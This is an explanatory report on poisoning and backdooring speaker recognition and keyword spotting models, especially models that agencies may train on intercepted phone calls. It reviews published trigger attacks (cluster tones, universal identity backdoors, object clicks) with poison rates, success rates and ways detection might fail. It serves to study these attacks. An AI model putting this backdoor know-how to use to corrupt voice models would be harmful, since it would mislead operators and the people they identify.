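# Poisoning speaker identification and keyword spotting models built from intercepted voice

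## How do machines recognise voices and keywords, and what does poisoning them mean?

Speaker recognition is the automatic recognition of people by their voices, and keyword spotting is the automatic detection of chosen words in speech. Both depend on models that learn from large collections of recordings. Banks use speaker recognition to check customers on the phone, and phone makers use keyword spotting to wake a voice assistant. *Backdoor Attacks against Voice Recognition Systems* (Yan, Lan and Yan, 2023) also lists telephony surveillance among the uses of voice recognition. In telephony surveillance, an agency or its contractor (the operator) records the calls and runs the models, while the person whose line is tapped (the caller) supplies the speech, usually without knowing it. Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data so that a model learns something its builders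 did not intend. If the operator trains models on intercepted calls, callers produce part of the training data and could conceivably poison it by phone.

### From a recording to a match

A speaker model converts a stretch of speech into a speaker embedding, a list of typically a few hundred numbers. It is trained so that embeddings of one person's recordings lie close together and embeddings of different people's recordings lie apart. The software usually begins by cutting the signal into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds and measuring each frame's energy in different frequency bands. A neural network turns those measurements into a more abstract description of each frame. A pooling step then computes statistics over all the frames, such as their mean and spread, so that a three-second remark and a ten-minute monologue produce lists of the same length. Among the designs that recur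 in the attack literature, x-vector and ECAPA-TDNN work from frequency measurements in this way, while RawNet3 learns directly from the waveform.

*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) divides the lifecycle of a speaker recognition system into training, enrolment and recognition (here, testing a call). The distinction matters because an attacker who can reach one stage may have no access to the others.

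To train the network, the operator needs many recordings, each labelled with its speaker. *MASTERKEY* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes one method, which compares the embedding of one recording with the average embedding of several recordings by a single speaker. The training program adjusts the network so that the two embeddings become more similar if the speaker is the same and less similar if not. After enough rounds, the network can usually distinguish between people whose voices were not in the training set, and the operator freezes it.

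Enrolment uses the frozen model. The operator runs it on one or more recordings of a person and averages the resulting embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_M$ into a voiceprint $v$:

$$v=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} e_m$$

The model itself does not change. Kamel and colleagues say real systems usually use one to three enrolment recordings, so each recording strongly affects the average.

To test a call, the software computes its embedding $e$ and scores it against the voiceprint by the cosine of the angle between the two:

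$$s=\frac{e\cdot v}{\lVert e\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The score runs from −1 to 1, and the software reports a match if the score reaches a threshold the operator has picked. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers. Two enrolment recordings of one person give (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), so the voiceprint is (0.7, 0.7). A later call with embedding (1, 0) scores 0.71 against it, and another with embedding (−0.6, 0.8) scores 0.14. At a threshold of 0.5, the software would report a match for the first call but not the second.

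Speaker verification tests a voice against one voiceprint, while speaker identification looks for the best match among many. Accidental matches become more likely as the number of voiceprints grows. Guo and colleagues measured how similar the voices of people outside a public dataset were to their closest match in it. The average cosine similarity was around 0.5 with 100 speakers in the dataset and above 0.7 with 900. A threshold strict enough for one suspect may therefore be far too loose for a large database.

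Identification can also be closed-set or open-set. A closed-set system always returns one of its known speakers, even when the person on the line is none of them, while an open-set system can return no match. An operator listening to strangers needs an open-set system, but many attack experiments use closed-set ones. *GDBACK* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), for instance, attacks models that choose among 251 speakers, drawn from either LibriSpeech (people reading audiobooks) or VoxCeleb1 (celebrities in interviews and other media). These models can return only the names in their training labels, so training and enrolment are one step. An attack that succeeds on them does not necessarily work on a system that enrols voiceprints after training.

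### Two ways to find a keyword

Keyword spotting can mean using a small classifier with a fixed set of words or searching speech that the operator has already converted into text or sound units, and the difference matters a good deal for poisoning.

Keyword spotting uses a small classifier, such as the one that wakes a voice assistant. *Deep Spoken Keyword Spotting* (López-Espejo, Tan and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual pipeline, in which a neural network takes in sound features and gives each short segment of audio a probability for every keyword, for "other speech" and for silence. In the paper's example, a network with the keywords "right" and "left" assigns a probability of 0.8 to "left" when a segment contains that word. A further step combines the probabilities over time, because segments overlap and the same spoken word could otherwise be detected twice. Adding a keyword may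 mean retraining the network.

An archive search leaves the choice of words until later. Yusuf and Saraçlar (2024), in *Written Term Detection Improves Spoken Term Detection*, describe the task: a user types a short query, and the system returns the utterances that probably contain it, with timestamps and confidence scores. The traditional method runs speech recognition over the whole archive. It keeps a lattice for each recording, meaning a compact record of the likely alternative readings, and builds a searchable index from the lattices. The alternatives help when the single best transcript is wrong, which happens often enough on poor audio. (The usual measure of transcription quality is the word error rate: errors divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.)

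Here the keyword list sits outside the model, so an analyst can add a surname and search last year's calls for it without retraining anything. López-Espejo and colleagues note that accuracy often drops for words missing from the recogniser's vocabulary. Names and slang are especially likely to be missing. A phonetic index reduces this problem by storing likely sequences of sounds instead of words and matching the query's pronunciation against them. Newer systems can skip transcripts and use a network trained to predict where a typed query occurs in the audio. According to Yusuf and Saraçlar, these systems are simpler to build but less accurate for short queries, and the storage and computation they need for searching grow in proportion to the length of the archive.

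*BEST-STD 2.0* (Singh, Arora and Demuynck, 2025) describes a modern relative of the phonetic index. The system converts speech into a sequence drawn from 1,024 learned sound tokens, and the user searches with a spoken example. It was tested on words whose text appeared in the training data, spoken by new speakers from LibriSpeech. On a scale where 1 means a perfect search, it scored 0.77 with faint background noise and 0.58 when the noise was louder than the speech. With strong echo added, those scores dropped to 0.68 and 0.45. A comparison system built on the output of a speech recogniser fell from 0.47 to 0.13 under noise alone. Noise makes searches miss words even without an attacker, so evidence that a planted trigger hides a keyword has to show more misses than noise alone would cause.

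Most attack papers test the small classifier, while intelligence use resembles the archive search. Convenient data probably explains much of the gap. According to *A Review of Speech-centric Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Feng, Hebbar and colleagues, 2023), the most common keyword dataset is Google's Speech Commands, which has 105,829 recordings of 35 everyday words by 2,618 speakers. Making a 35-word classifier answer "stop" does not show that a trigger could hide a surname from an archive search. To do that, the trigger would have to corrupt both the recogniser's transcript and the alternatives in the lattice, which looks harder.

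### What poisoning changes

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines poisoning as an attack during the training stage. In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the training data by inserting recordings or modifying existing ones. Some poisoning makes the model worse for everybody, and some changes its answers for a few inputs picked in advance. A backdoor trains the model to give the attacker's chosen answer when an input contains a trigger, which for audio can be an added sound or a feature of the voice itself. The model behaves normally on other inputs.

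Xiong and colleagues recently demonstrated an attack whose trigger is a filter that slightly delays some frequencies relative to others but leaves the words and most of the sound quality intact. They applied it to randomly selected training recordings, relabelled those recordings as one target speaker, and trained the models as usual. The models then identified other people's recordings with the same filter applied as the target speaker more than 94% of the time in all six combinations of model and dataset, and their accuracy on clean speech stayed close to that of unpoisoned models.

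Ordinary training is enough because the poisoned recordings become part of what the training program tries to get right. Let $p$ be the poison rate, the share of training recordings that are poisoned. The average loss over the training set is then

$$L(\theta)=(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]+p\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{poisoned}}\big[\ell(f_\theta(T(x)),t)\big]$$

where $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, $x$ is a recording and $y$ its correct label, $T$ is the operation that adds the trigger, $t$ is the output the attacker wants, and $\ell$ is a number that grows with the model's error. The left-hand term keeps the model accurate on clean speech. The right-hand term ties the trigger to $t$. An operator who trains on the mixed data minimises the whole sum without knowing that it has two parts. The parts need not conflict much, because clean recordings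 lack the trigger, and a large network can often satisfy both. Guo and colleagues write down the same pair of goals for a speaker verifier, with an adjustable weight in place of the poison rate. In their version the wanted output is an embedding close to the voiceprints under attack, since a verifier does not return names.

The formula does not specify who assigns the label $t$ in the training data. In dirty-label poisoning the attacker also falsifies the labels, as Xiong and colleagues did. In clean-label poisoning the labels stay correct, so the model has to learn the link between the trigger and $t$ from recordings that truly belong under $t$. NIST notes that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples, but calls their assumptions more realistic. Its example is malware detection, where attackers can submit files to a shared platform but outside tools such as antivirus signatures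 determine the labels. A tapped caller is in much the same position, providing the recording while somebody else labels it.

A machine may assign the labels. Yusuf and Saraçlar mention a common shortcut in which developers train a first recogniser on a small transcribed set, run it over untranscribed speech and add the results to the training data. Labels made this way, called pseudo-labels, blur the line between clean-label and dirty-label poisoning, because a caller who cannot edit a label might still speak in a way that makes the labelling model assign a wrong one.

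According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and test data. The attacker has to get a trigger into the training set and later present it to the finished model. This is hard for an outsider attacking a bank, but a caller whose line stays tapped supplies both kinds of data, provided that the operator trains on the calls.

Poisoning differs from evasion, which is NIST's term for fooling a finished model. In evasion, the attacker alters the sound at test time, for example by adding a faint computed noise that changes the model's answer, without changing the model. Replayed recordings and cloned voices also work at test time. Kamel and colleagues report that most published attacks on voice authentication are such attacks, partly because they need no access to the training process. Their effect ends with the call, whereas a backdoor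 stays until the operator replaces or repairs the model. Bad recordings at enrolment also leave the model unchanged, but they shift one stored voiceprint.

### Reading the numbers

Papers on backdoors report how much data the attacker poisoned, how often the trigger works, and how well the model still works without the trigger.

For example, an operator might train a speaker model on 100,000 recordings, 100 from each of 1,000 people. An attacker puts a trigger into 1,000 recordings by other people and relabels them as one target speaker. The poison rate is only 1%, but that is as many recordings as ten people contributed, and the target's label now covers 1,000 poisoned recordings and 100 genuine ones. For a caller who can add only their own calls, the number of poisoned recordings is more informative than the poison rate.

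After training, the operator enrols the target from clean recordings. The attacker then adds the trigger to 500 new recordings of other people, and 460 of them match the target's voiceprint. The attack success rate is 460/500, or 92%. (It would be wise to run the same 500 recordings without the trigger too, since a few might match by accident.)

The operator tests the model on clean speech. At a threshold of 0.5, it wrongly rejects 20 of 1,000 pairs of recordings by the same person and wrongly accepts 200 of 10,000 pairs by different people. Both error rates are 2%, so the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the two match, is also 2%. If an unpoisoned model would have scored 1.9%, the result looks normal. The test cannot reveal the backdoor because it contains no recordings with the trigger.

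Among the backdoor attacks on speaker models that Kamel and colleagues tabulate, the stated poison rates range from about 1% to 15% of the training recordings, and the success rates from 63.5% to 100%. A poison rate can refer to either training or enrolment recordings, so readers need to know which set it describes. One poisoning attack in the same table used 10% of the training recordings and 50% of the enrolment recordings, so it required far more than the 10% figure alone suggests.

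An operator who screened 50,000 calls a day against one voiceprint at a 2% false-accept rate would get about 1,000 false matches daily. Most operators would surely raise the match threshold and accept more misses. A call containing the trigger would then need a higher score to pass, so an attack that succeeds 92% of the time at the equal-error threshold could succeed considerably less often at the operator's threshold.

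## Do agencies build voice models from intercepted calls, and who labels the recordings?

A caller can poison a model by phone only if the operator trains that model on calls. Agencies have run voice software on intercepted speech for more than twenty years, and there is good evidence that they make voiceprints from it. The evidence that they also train models on intercepted speech is weaker, and the best of that evidence concerns transcription, not speaker recognition.

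### Making voiceprints from intercepts

Most of what outsiders know about voice work at the US National Security Agency (NSA) comes from documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, gave to journalists. In 2018, The Intercept reported, based on documents from 2004 to 2012, that NSA analysts had made voiceprints of Osama bin Laden and two other Al Qaeda leaders. The analysts used one of these voiceprints to recognise its speaker in audio files posted online. A presentation in the same archive describes a system called Voice in Real Time (Voice RT) that turned Iraqi intercepts into voiceprints.

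The documents often call a voiceprint a "model", which can be confusing. In *Finding Nuggets — Quickly — in a Heap of Voice Collection* (2011), an article in the internal NSA newsletter SIDtoday, an analyst described how hard it was to convince veteran linguists that a "statistically generated voice model" could find a target who had changed phone numbers. That model represents one person, so making it or adding more of that person's calls to it is enrolment rather than training.

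Newsletter articles are weak evidence of how well a system worked, since their writers were usually promoting it. The Intercept warns that announcements of future plans can be hard to tell from descriptions of working systems, and the NSA would neither confirm nor deny the material. But GCHQ's *Voice Fax User Group January 2008* (2008), the minutes of a meeting at Britain's signals intelligence agency, records that staff saw Voice RT offering speaker identification, transcription and phonetic search on a visit to the NSA in late November 2007.

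Agency documents also cover keyword search. SIDtoday's *For Media Mining, the Future Is Now!* (2006) describes RHINEHART, a tool built around commercial software from Nexidia. It checked incoming calls against word lists and let analysts search months of old traffic. By 2010 Voice RT offered phonetic keyword search in more than 25 languages, according to GCHQ's *Innov8 Voice Analytics Experiment Profile* (2010), a plan for a joint trial with the NSA.

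US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) wants voiceprints from calls made in its detention centres. Biometric Update's *ICE seeks voice biometrics to identify detainees, outside callers* describes the agency's October 2026 request for information from industry. The system would build voice profiles from existing recordings, without an enrolment session or the speaker's cooperation. It would also compare the voice of the person who answers a detainee's call with a profile tied to the dialled number, so ICE could hold voiceprints of people outside detention too. A human would have to confirm each match and treat it as a lead. ICE was still doing market research and had not chosen a contractor. The reported requirements cover enrolment and matching but do not mention training models on the calls.

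Prisons can already buy a similar system. *New AI listens to every prison call to identify speakers* (Stan, 2026) describes Verus Voice AI, which the Texas company LEO Technologies launched in July 2026. It looks for prisoners who make calls using somebody else's PIN, and the company says it builds and tracks voice identities continuously. That could mean that each new call updates a stored voiceprint, or only that the software checks each new call against it. Either way, the company is describing enrolment and matching, not training, though somebody else's speech could contaminate the voiceprint if calls do update it.

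### Training on intercepts

The clearest evidence of training comes from a leaked December 2009 paper by the SIRDCC Speech Technology Working Group, a group of specialists serving GCHQ and the Security Service (MI5). *SIRDCC Speech Technology WG assessment of current STT technology* (2009) assessed the speech recognition systems available to buy. The main difficulty was that these systems had been trained on openly collected speech, with a strong bias towards US English, and most of the agencies' targets did not talk like that. Many of the large public collections were rather artificial conversations between paid volunteers, often college students.

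So the agencies made their own training data. They had 75 hours of intercepted speech transcribed, of which 56 hours formed a collection of mostly Northern Irish voices. Staff and vendors used that collection to train and test three recognisers, from the American companies BBN and IBM and from SAIL Labs in Vienna. After some retuning, the BBN system had a word error rate of 60%, IBM's 76% and SAIL's 101%. (A rate above 100% is possible because a recogniser can insert words that nobody spoke.)

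According to the working group, the NSA had invested heavily in transcribed collections of its own intercepts, in American English and a growing range of other languages, and used them to train the BBN system. On one US-English monitoring task, training on matching recordings cut the word error rate by about 13 percentage points compared with a model built from public data, which gives an agency good reason to train on the calls it intercepts.

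This paper deserves more weight than the newsletters because it was written to advise colleagues on what to buy, and it reports poor results, high costs and even the inexperience of the IBM engineer who helped. It also describes a way to avoid acoustic training. GCHQ took BBN's standard recogniser, adjusted the word probabilities it used, and reliably detected telephone numbers spoken by Caribbean drug runners, even though the recogniser's word error rate was above 100%. An operator who wants to detect only a few words may therefore never train on a caller's audio.

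The evidence that agencies train speaker-recognition models on intercepted calls is indirect. GCHQ staff visited the NSA in 2007 partly to learn how it built its speaker-identification systems and to arrange exchanges of datasets and models. An agency with a huge store of telephone speech would probably use it to train such systems. But the minutes do not identify the training recordings, and Cusmariu (2006), in *Technology that Identifies People by the Sound of Their Voices*, credits the NSA's voice-matching software to MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, working under contract. The laboratory may have trained the software partly or wholly on public collections.

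In the most important recent case, Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, has been building a language model similar to ChatGPT from intercepted Palestinian communications, according to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, part of a joint investigation published in 2025. Three Israeli security sources confirmed that the model existed, and an intelligence officer who said he led the project had discussed it in a public lecture. One source put the training data at 100 billion words of Arabic, obtained partly through surveillance. The army did not answer specific questions, and it was unclear whether the model had been deployed.

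The published accounts do not settle whether the unit trained on audio or only on text, though text seems more likely. The Guardian, a partner in the investigation, wrote of "telephone conversations and text messages" in an article the Irish Examiner carried as *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*. But the data was counted in words, which suggests text, and one of +972's sources said the data was needed because no transcripts of such conversations existed online. If the unit trained only on text, the calls reached the model as transcripts, and an acoustic trigger could have had an effect only by changing the transcript.

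Machines probably wrote most of those transcripts, because human transcription would have been expensive. At 150 words a minute, 100 billion words is about 11 million hours of talk. Careful transcription cost the British agencies about £1,500 per hour of speech in 2009. Even if calls supplied only 1% of the words, transcribing those 110,000 hours at that rate would cost about £165 million. +972 Magazine also reports that Unit 8200 already had smaller models that transcribed spoken Arabic.

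The British agencies paid for every hour, so they had to choose which calls to use. The Israeli project could also use calls from people who were of no particular interest. According to one of the sources, even a call telling a friend to come outside was "gold" to Unit 8200 as training data.

Some contracts may limit such reuse. ICE is separately exploring a platform that would take in live wiretaps, according to Biometric Update's *ICE seeks AI platform to analyze billions of investigative records*. La Nación's *El ICE estudia un contrato tecnológico* appears to describe the same project. It reports that the platform would transcribe recordings automatically, and that agents' queries and case data could not be used to train outside commercial or public models. As reported, that restriction would not rule out training a private model inside the agency.

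### From a call to a training set

Between a caller's mouth and a training set there are several stages at which software or people can alter, discard or mislabel the speech.

The operator first captures a line because of its number, its user or its location. The Intercept reports that in 2007 the NSA targeted the phones of as many as possible of the 143 Iranians who came to New York with President Ahmadinejad. Some systems store the two ends of a call separately and others merge them. The British group's Northern Irish recordings were merged, and the group thought this might explain why the word error rate on them was 62.5%, when results in other languages had suggested a rate closer to 50%.

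Software then filters out unwanted recordings. During the Iranian visit, the NSA ran speech detection so that analysts would not have to listen to audio without speech. The 2010 plan for the GCHQ–NSA trial added tests for the speaker's sex and then the language. In the plan's example, recordings classified as male would go on to the language test, and processing of all others would stop. Wanted and unwanted files would be stored separately. Recordings of a caller whom the software repeatedly misclassified might therefore never reach a training set.

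Diarisation comes next if both people are on one track. The software cuts the recording into short stretches, compares their embeddings and groups the ones that sound alike, ideally producing one group per speaker. It makes mistakes when people interrupt each other, when somebody says only "yeah", or when a third person takes the phone. If it puts a stretch in the wrong group, one person's voice ends up in another person's file, and the error affects every later stage.

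The operator can now attach a name or a transcript and store the result with the phone number, date and other details. Most recordings are only stored in the searchable archive. In 2006, SIDtoday announced that Voice RT would index a million recordings a day at its Baghdad site. At an average of one minute each, that would be nearly 17,000 hours of audio daily, whereas the British agencies had transcribed a total of 75 hours by the end of 2009. These are different agencies, and the Baghdad figure was a design target, but the gap is so large that probably almost none of the intercepted calls became transcribed training data, even though nearly all of them could be searched.

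Planted recordings could matter a good deal in a small collection. One hour of speech is 1.8% of a 56-hour collection, which is within the range of poison rates that Kamel and colleagues found in published backdoor attacks on speaker models. Someone who talked for an hour every day for a year would add about 3.3 million words to Unit 8200's 100 billion, or 0.003%. The 56-hour collection was harder to get into, and professional transcribers had checked every word, whereas a person could probably get into Unit 8200's collection just by making calls.

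Models can also be retrained somewhere other than where the speech was intercepted. SIRDCC Speech Technology Working Group members noted that the NSA had considerable difficulty releasing intercepts, and that GCHQ hoped to get the models trained on them instead. According to the GCHQ minutes, too, the NSA could share models but for legal reasons could not send raw datasets. An agency that receives a model this way also receives whatever the model learned from the training speech, and cannot check the recordings.

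Unusual voices may get more attention than ordinary ones. After a failed airliner bombing in December 2009, NSA researchers built a tool to find people in Yemen who were electronically disguising their voices. NSA's *Finding a Modified Voice in SIGINT Traffic* says the tool combined speech detection, speaker recognition and anomaly detection, which looks for recordings unlike the rest. The Intercept reports that the tool found at least 80 examples in more than a million pieces of audio. Those callers were trying to evade recognition rather than poison a model, but the same filter could pick out a caller who used a strange voice as a poisoning trigger.

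### Four ways to get a label

An operator needs recordings labelled with who is talking to train a speaker model, and with what the person is saying to train a recogniser. These labels can come from an analyst, the phone number or account, clustering, or another model.

Analysts are usually the best source of labels. Cusmariu noted that transcribers who had worked on the same targets for a long time could sometimes recognise a person by voice and manner of speaking alone. Analysts also hear names, family news and references to earlier calls, which speaker embeddings are not meant to capture. But they are expensive, and they still make mistakes when tired or hurried. The software's suggestions can also mislead them. An analyst who sees "probably Ahmed, 87%" before playing a recording may think they hear Ahmed even when someone else is speaking. If the operator later trains on the confirmed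 matches, some of the labels will be the old model's guesses rather than independent human judgments.

Every call comes with a phone number or account that can be used as a label without extra work. But it identifies a subscription rather than a speaker, and people lend phones. In prisons the problem is bad enough to support a product. A LEO executive told Stan that PINs can be "shared, coerced, or swapped amongst inmates". Biometric Update lists account sharing, call forwarding and three-way calls among the things ICE wants its software to catch. These errors are systematic. If a man's brother uses his phone every Sunday, the operator keeps collecting the brother's voice under the man's name, and more data does not average out the error. A caller can also falsify this label more easily than any other, by handing someone else the phone.

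Investigators can check the number against other evidence. Biometric Update's *EU program creates criminal network investigation platform with Phonexia voice biometrics* describes a police platform that combines speaker identification with network analysis, which maps who is in contact with whom. The surveillance company VASTech's *Evaluation of the practicality of brute force* (2009) recommended using network analysis to choose a promising subset of calls before testing any voices. That should reduce accidental matches, but it helps much less with the brother, who probably calls the same relatives.

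Clustering software can group recordings by speaker without names. It computes an embedding for each recording and groups those that score above some threshold against each other, and the operator treats each group as a single unknown speaker. Suppose two of a woman's calls from her own mobile score 0.8 against each other, her call over a noisy radio link scores 0.4 against them, and her sister's calls score 0.6. At a threshold of 0.7, the software keeps the sister out but treats the woman as two speakers. At 0.3, it groups all the woman's calls together but includes her sister's. No threshold gets both right, because the radio link distorts the woman's voice so much that her sister's calls match her mobile calls better than her own radio call does. SIDtoday's *How Is Human Language Technology (HLT) Progressing?* (2011) reports that noisy radio seriously degraded results at the NSA's Georgia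 site, although analysts could still find target speakers on unknown frequencies.

The easy way to label the words in a recording is to use another model's transcript, but the transcript can be badly wrong. The SIRDCC Speech Technology Working Group printed a sample in which a speaker said something close to "great, OK, that's perfect" and the unadapted BBN recogniser produced "critical credit book books post post purple". Nonsense like that is fairly easy to filter out because the recogniser usually gives it a low confidence score. Fluent mistakes are worse. If a surname was missing from a recogniser's training data, the recogniser may replace it with the same common word every time, with a high confidence score, and a new model trained on those transcripts will learn the substitution.

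### Learning from calls that nobody has labelled

An operator can begin with a model built from speech whose speakers are known. NIST (2010) listed several telephone collections of this kind, the largest of which, Mixer 1/2, had more than 2,224 speakers and 13,769 conversations. NIST also runs the evaluations in which companies and universities test their speaker recognition systems, and The Intercept reports that the NSA has funded NIST's speech group since 1996. But a model that does well on recruited volunteers can do worse on another country's accents, handsets and networks. An operator can use unlabelled intercepts to narrow this gap with little effort.

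The gentlest method leaves the network untouched. The operator runs it over a large batch of local calls, averages all the embeddings into one list of numbers $\mu$, and subtracts that average from each embedding before comparing voices:

$$e'=e-\mu$$

This removes some of what all the calls have in common, such as the sound of the local phone system, and leaves more of what distinguishes the speakers. One caller has little influence over it. If a caller supplies $k$ of the $N$ recordings, with average embedding $c$, and the other recordings average $\mu_0$, then the caller moves the overall average by

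$$\mu-\mu_0=\frac{k}{N}\,(c-\mu_0)$$

With 50 recordings out of 10,000, that is 0.5% of the distance between the caller's voice and everybody else's.

Pseudo-label training changes the network itself. The operator clusters the unlabelled recordings, numbers each cluster as if it were a separate speaker, and trains the network to tell the clusters apart. The operator then clusters the retrained network's new embeddings and repeats the cycle. Scattered clustering mistakes tend to disappear over the rounds, because a misplaced recording usually ends up closer to its speaker's other calls, but consistent mistakes can get worse. If all the calls a man makes from one handset form their own cluster, training teaches the network to treat the handset as part of his identity, and the next round separates those calls more firmly. A sound that a caller adds to every call could have the same effect without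 anyone assigning a false label by hand.

Operators can train recognisers in much the same way, using a first model's transcripts as training data, a shortcut that Yusuf and Saraçlar mention. They normally keep only the transcripts with high confidence scores. At the 60% word error rate of 2009, few would have been worth keeping. Recognisers have improved enormously since then, which makes the method more practical and removes much of the cost that once kept ordinary calls out of training.

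Agencies are most tempted to do this for languages with little transcribed speech. In 2011 SIDtoday reported that a shortage of training data was holding back transcription in Pashto and Farsi. The same year IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, announced a programme called Babel, which The Intercept (2015) describes as an effort to make speech search quickly available in any human language. When a language has little transcribed speech, the first recogniser makes more mistakes, fewer people can check its transcripts, and each caller supplies a larger share of the speech.

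## How have poisoned recordings planted triggers in speaker recognition models?

In speaker verification, the operator usually enrols people after the model is trained, and their voices were probably never in the training set. The set has no labels for them, so the attacker cannot use the relabelling that works against closed-set models. The attacker can only influence where the network places triggered recordings among its embeddings and hope that the operator enrols someone whose embedding is nearby.

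### A trigger for each cluster of voices

As a comparison, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attack Against Speaker Verification*, tried the obvious approach of putting the same faint tone into recordings by all the training speakers, so that the network would associate the tone with everybody. It succeeded at most 2.5% of the time in three of their four combinations of model and dataset. In the fourth it succeeded 99.5% of the time, but the equal error rate rose from 12.0% to 21.1%. The network had become so bad at telling people apart that an operator would surely have noticed.

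Their own attack sorts the training speakers into 20 clusters of similar voices. An existing speaker model computes an embedding for each recording, the attacker averages the embeddings for each speaker, and a standard clustering program groups the averages. The attacker then adds a tone to some of the recordings in each cluster, using a different frequency for each cluster. To attack the finished verifier, the attacker submits the 20 trigger tones one after another and succeeds if the verifier accepts any of them.

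A little geometry helps to explain why this can reach people enrolled later. Suppose a cluster contains $n$ speakers whose voiceprints $v_1,\dots,v_n$ all have length 1, and that the average cosine similarity between two different speakers is $\rho$. If the trigger appears in recordings by all of them, the network can do fairly well by placing triggered recordings at the centre of the cluster, in the direction of the average $\bar v$. The average similarity between the speakers and that centre equals the length of $\bar v$:

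$$\lVert\bar v\rVert=\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}\approx\sqrt{\rho}\quad\text{for large } n$$

The square root of a number between 0 and 1 is larger than the number, so the centre resembles the speakers more than they resemble each other. It also resembles a newcomer whose voice is as similar to theirs as theirs are to one another. If $\rho$ is 0.4, the trigger scores about 0.63 against the newcomer's voiceprint and passes at a threshold of 0.5. With a single trigger for all the training speakers, $\rho$ might be 0.05, and the trigger would score only 0.22. The network could raise that score by squeezing everybody's embeddings together, which is presumably what happened in the combination with the 99.5% success rate. (The numbers here are invented, and a real network will not put the trigger exactly at the centre.)

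Zhai and colleagues tested two network designs, x-vector and the older d-vector, with triggers in 15% of the training recordings. On TIMIT, a collection of 630 people reading ten sentences each, the attack succeeded against 63.5% of enrolments with d-vector and 47.3% with x-vector. On 500 speakers from VoxCeleb, the rates were 52.0% and 45.0%. The rate was at most 4.0% with unpoisoned models, so chance matches explain little of the effect. Poisoning raised the equal error rate by about one percentage point in three of the four combinations of network and dataset, and by 4.4 points in the other. Using more clusters generally improved the attack but meant there were more triggers to try.

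Kamel and colleagues consider the need for many triggers a drawback. This matters less on a tapped line than at a bank, because there is no reason for an intercept system to lock a caller out after several failed matches. But the attacker cannot choose whom to match, so the method would be better for creating false leads than for impersonating a particular person.

I would be wrong to read much into the labels here without looking at the access behind them.

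Zhai and colleagues add the tone to recordings that apparently stay under their speakers' names, since they do not mention falsifying any labels. However, they assume full access to the training set, because the trigger has to appear in recordings by many people with similar voices. A caller could add a tone only to their own calls.

The datasets were also small and the verifiers weak. Even without poisoning, the VoxCeleb models had equal error rates above 11%, which implies a loose threshold. Fortier, Joshi and colleagues (2025) report in *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* that the clustering method failed on VoxCeleb2, which has 5,994 speakers in its training set. They give no figures for that attempt, but its failure is a reason to doubt that the 2020 results carry over to larger models.

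### A voice that matches everybody

The attacker's own voice can also be the trigger. In *A Universal Identity Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification based on Siamese Network*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2023) trained a verifier to accept the attacker as anyone the operator might enrol. Guo and colleagues pursued a similar aim with a universal trigger, which they also tested over a telephone network.

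Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker runs the training, as a contractor might. In the stronger version of their attack, the attacker adds a term to the training loss that rewards similarity between the attacker's voice and every other speaker's average embedding. The attack counted as successful if at least one of several attempts passed. When anything the attacker said could serve as the trigger, it succeeded 91.0% of the time on TIMIT and 74.8% on VoxCeleb1. The poisoned models had equal error rates of 4.6% and 13.9%, compared with 4.3% and 12.0% for unpoisoned models.

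The weaker version is more relevant to callers. It does not change the loss, but replaces some of other people's recordings with the attacker's, so that the attacker's voice appears under many names. Its success rate dropped to 36.1% on TIMIT and 22.1% on VoxCeleb1. Zhao and colleagues explain that ordinary training works against this attack. Training pulls recordings under the same name together, which moves the attacker's voice towards other people's, but it also pushes recordings under different names apart, including the attacker's own recordings that are now under different names.

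If the operator used phone numbers as speaker labels, someone who talked on many other people's phones would create roughly this kind of error. The experiment suggests that such mislabelling does some harm but is a poor way to build a master voice. It probably also overstates what a caller could do, because Zhao and colleagues could choose which training batches to alter.

### Clicks aimed at particular speakers

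Fortier and colleagues used clicks from everyday objects such as pens, keyboards and computer mice as triggers. Each click lasts about a fifth of a second and can occur anywhere in a recording, so the attacker doesn't need to know how the operator will cut up the audio. Unlike a faint tone, a click is easy to hear, but it sounds like something that could happen on any call.

The attack starts with speaker identification. For each target, the attacker chooses a different click and a different group of other speakers, adds the click to 20% of their recordings and changes the labels on those recordings to the target's name. The other 80% stay clean, as do all recordings by speakers outside the groups.

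With one target, the attacker altered 1,062 recordings by 250 people, only 0.85% of the training set. But the set averaged about 21 recordings per speaker (124,459 recordings by 5,994 speakers), so about 98% of the recordings under the target's name would have been false. An operator might find this attack just by counting the recordings per speaker.

The model, an ECAPA-TDNN, identified other people as the target in 97.49% of tests with the click. Its accuracy on clean recordings was 92.14%, compared with 92.17% for an unpoisoned model. Training included added noise and simulated echo, a common way to make a model more robust, but the model still learned the click.

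The attack was generally less reliable with more targets. When the click was as loud as the average training recording, success averaged 83.72% for five targets, 72.29% for ten, 75.40% for twenty and 65.98% for fifty. With fifty targets, success rates for individual clicks ranged from 50.33% to 93.20%. Fortier and colleagues suggest that the network may learn the most distinctive clicks and treat weaker ones as noise, though they did not test this.

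A lack of examples for the later clicks may also have contributed to the drop at fifty targets. The attacker poisoned 20,700 recordings, or 16.63% of the training set, for both twenty and fifty targets. That left about 1,035 poisoned recordings per click with twenty targets but only 414 with fifty. Clean accuracy fell little in either case and was still 91.05% with fifty targets.

The volume of the clicks also affected the attack's success. The researchers trained some models with clicks at varying volumes, between about half and twice the energy of the speech, and then tested them at fixed volumes. Against one target, the success rate ranged from 84.83% to 93.32%. The paper doesn't make clear which end of its decibel scale is louder, but Fortier and colleagues conclude that louder clicks work better. Even the quietest clicks were not far below the level of speech, so the experiment provides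 little evidence about whether a pen clicking in the background would work.

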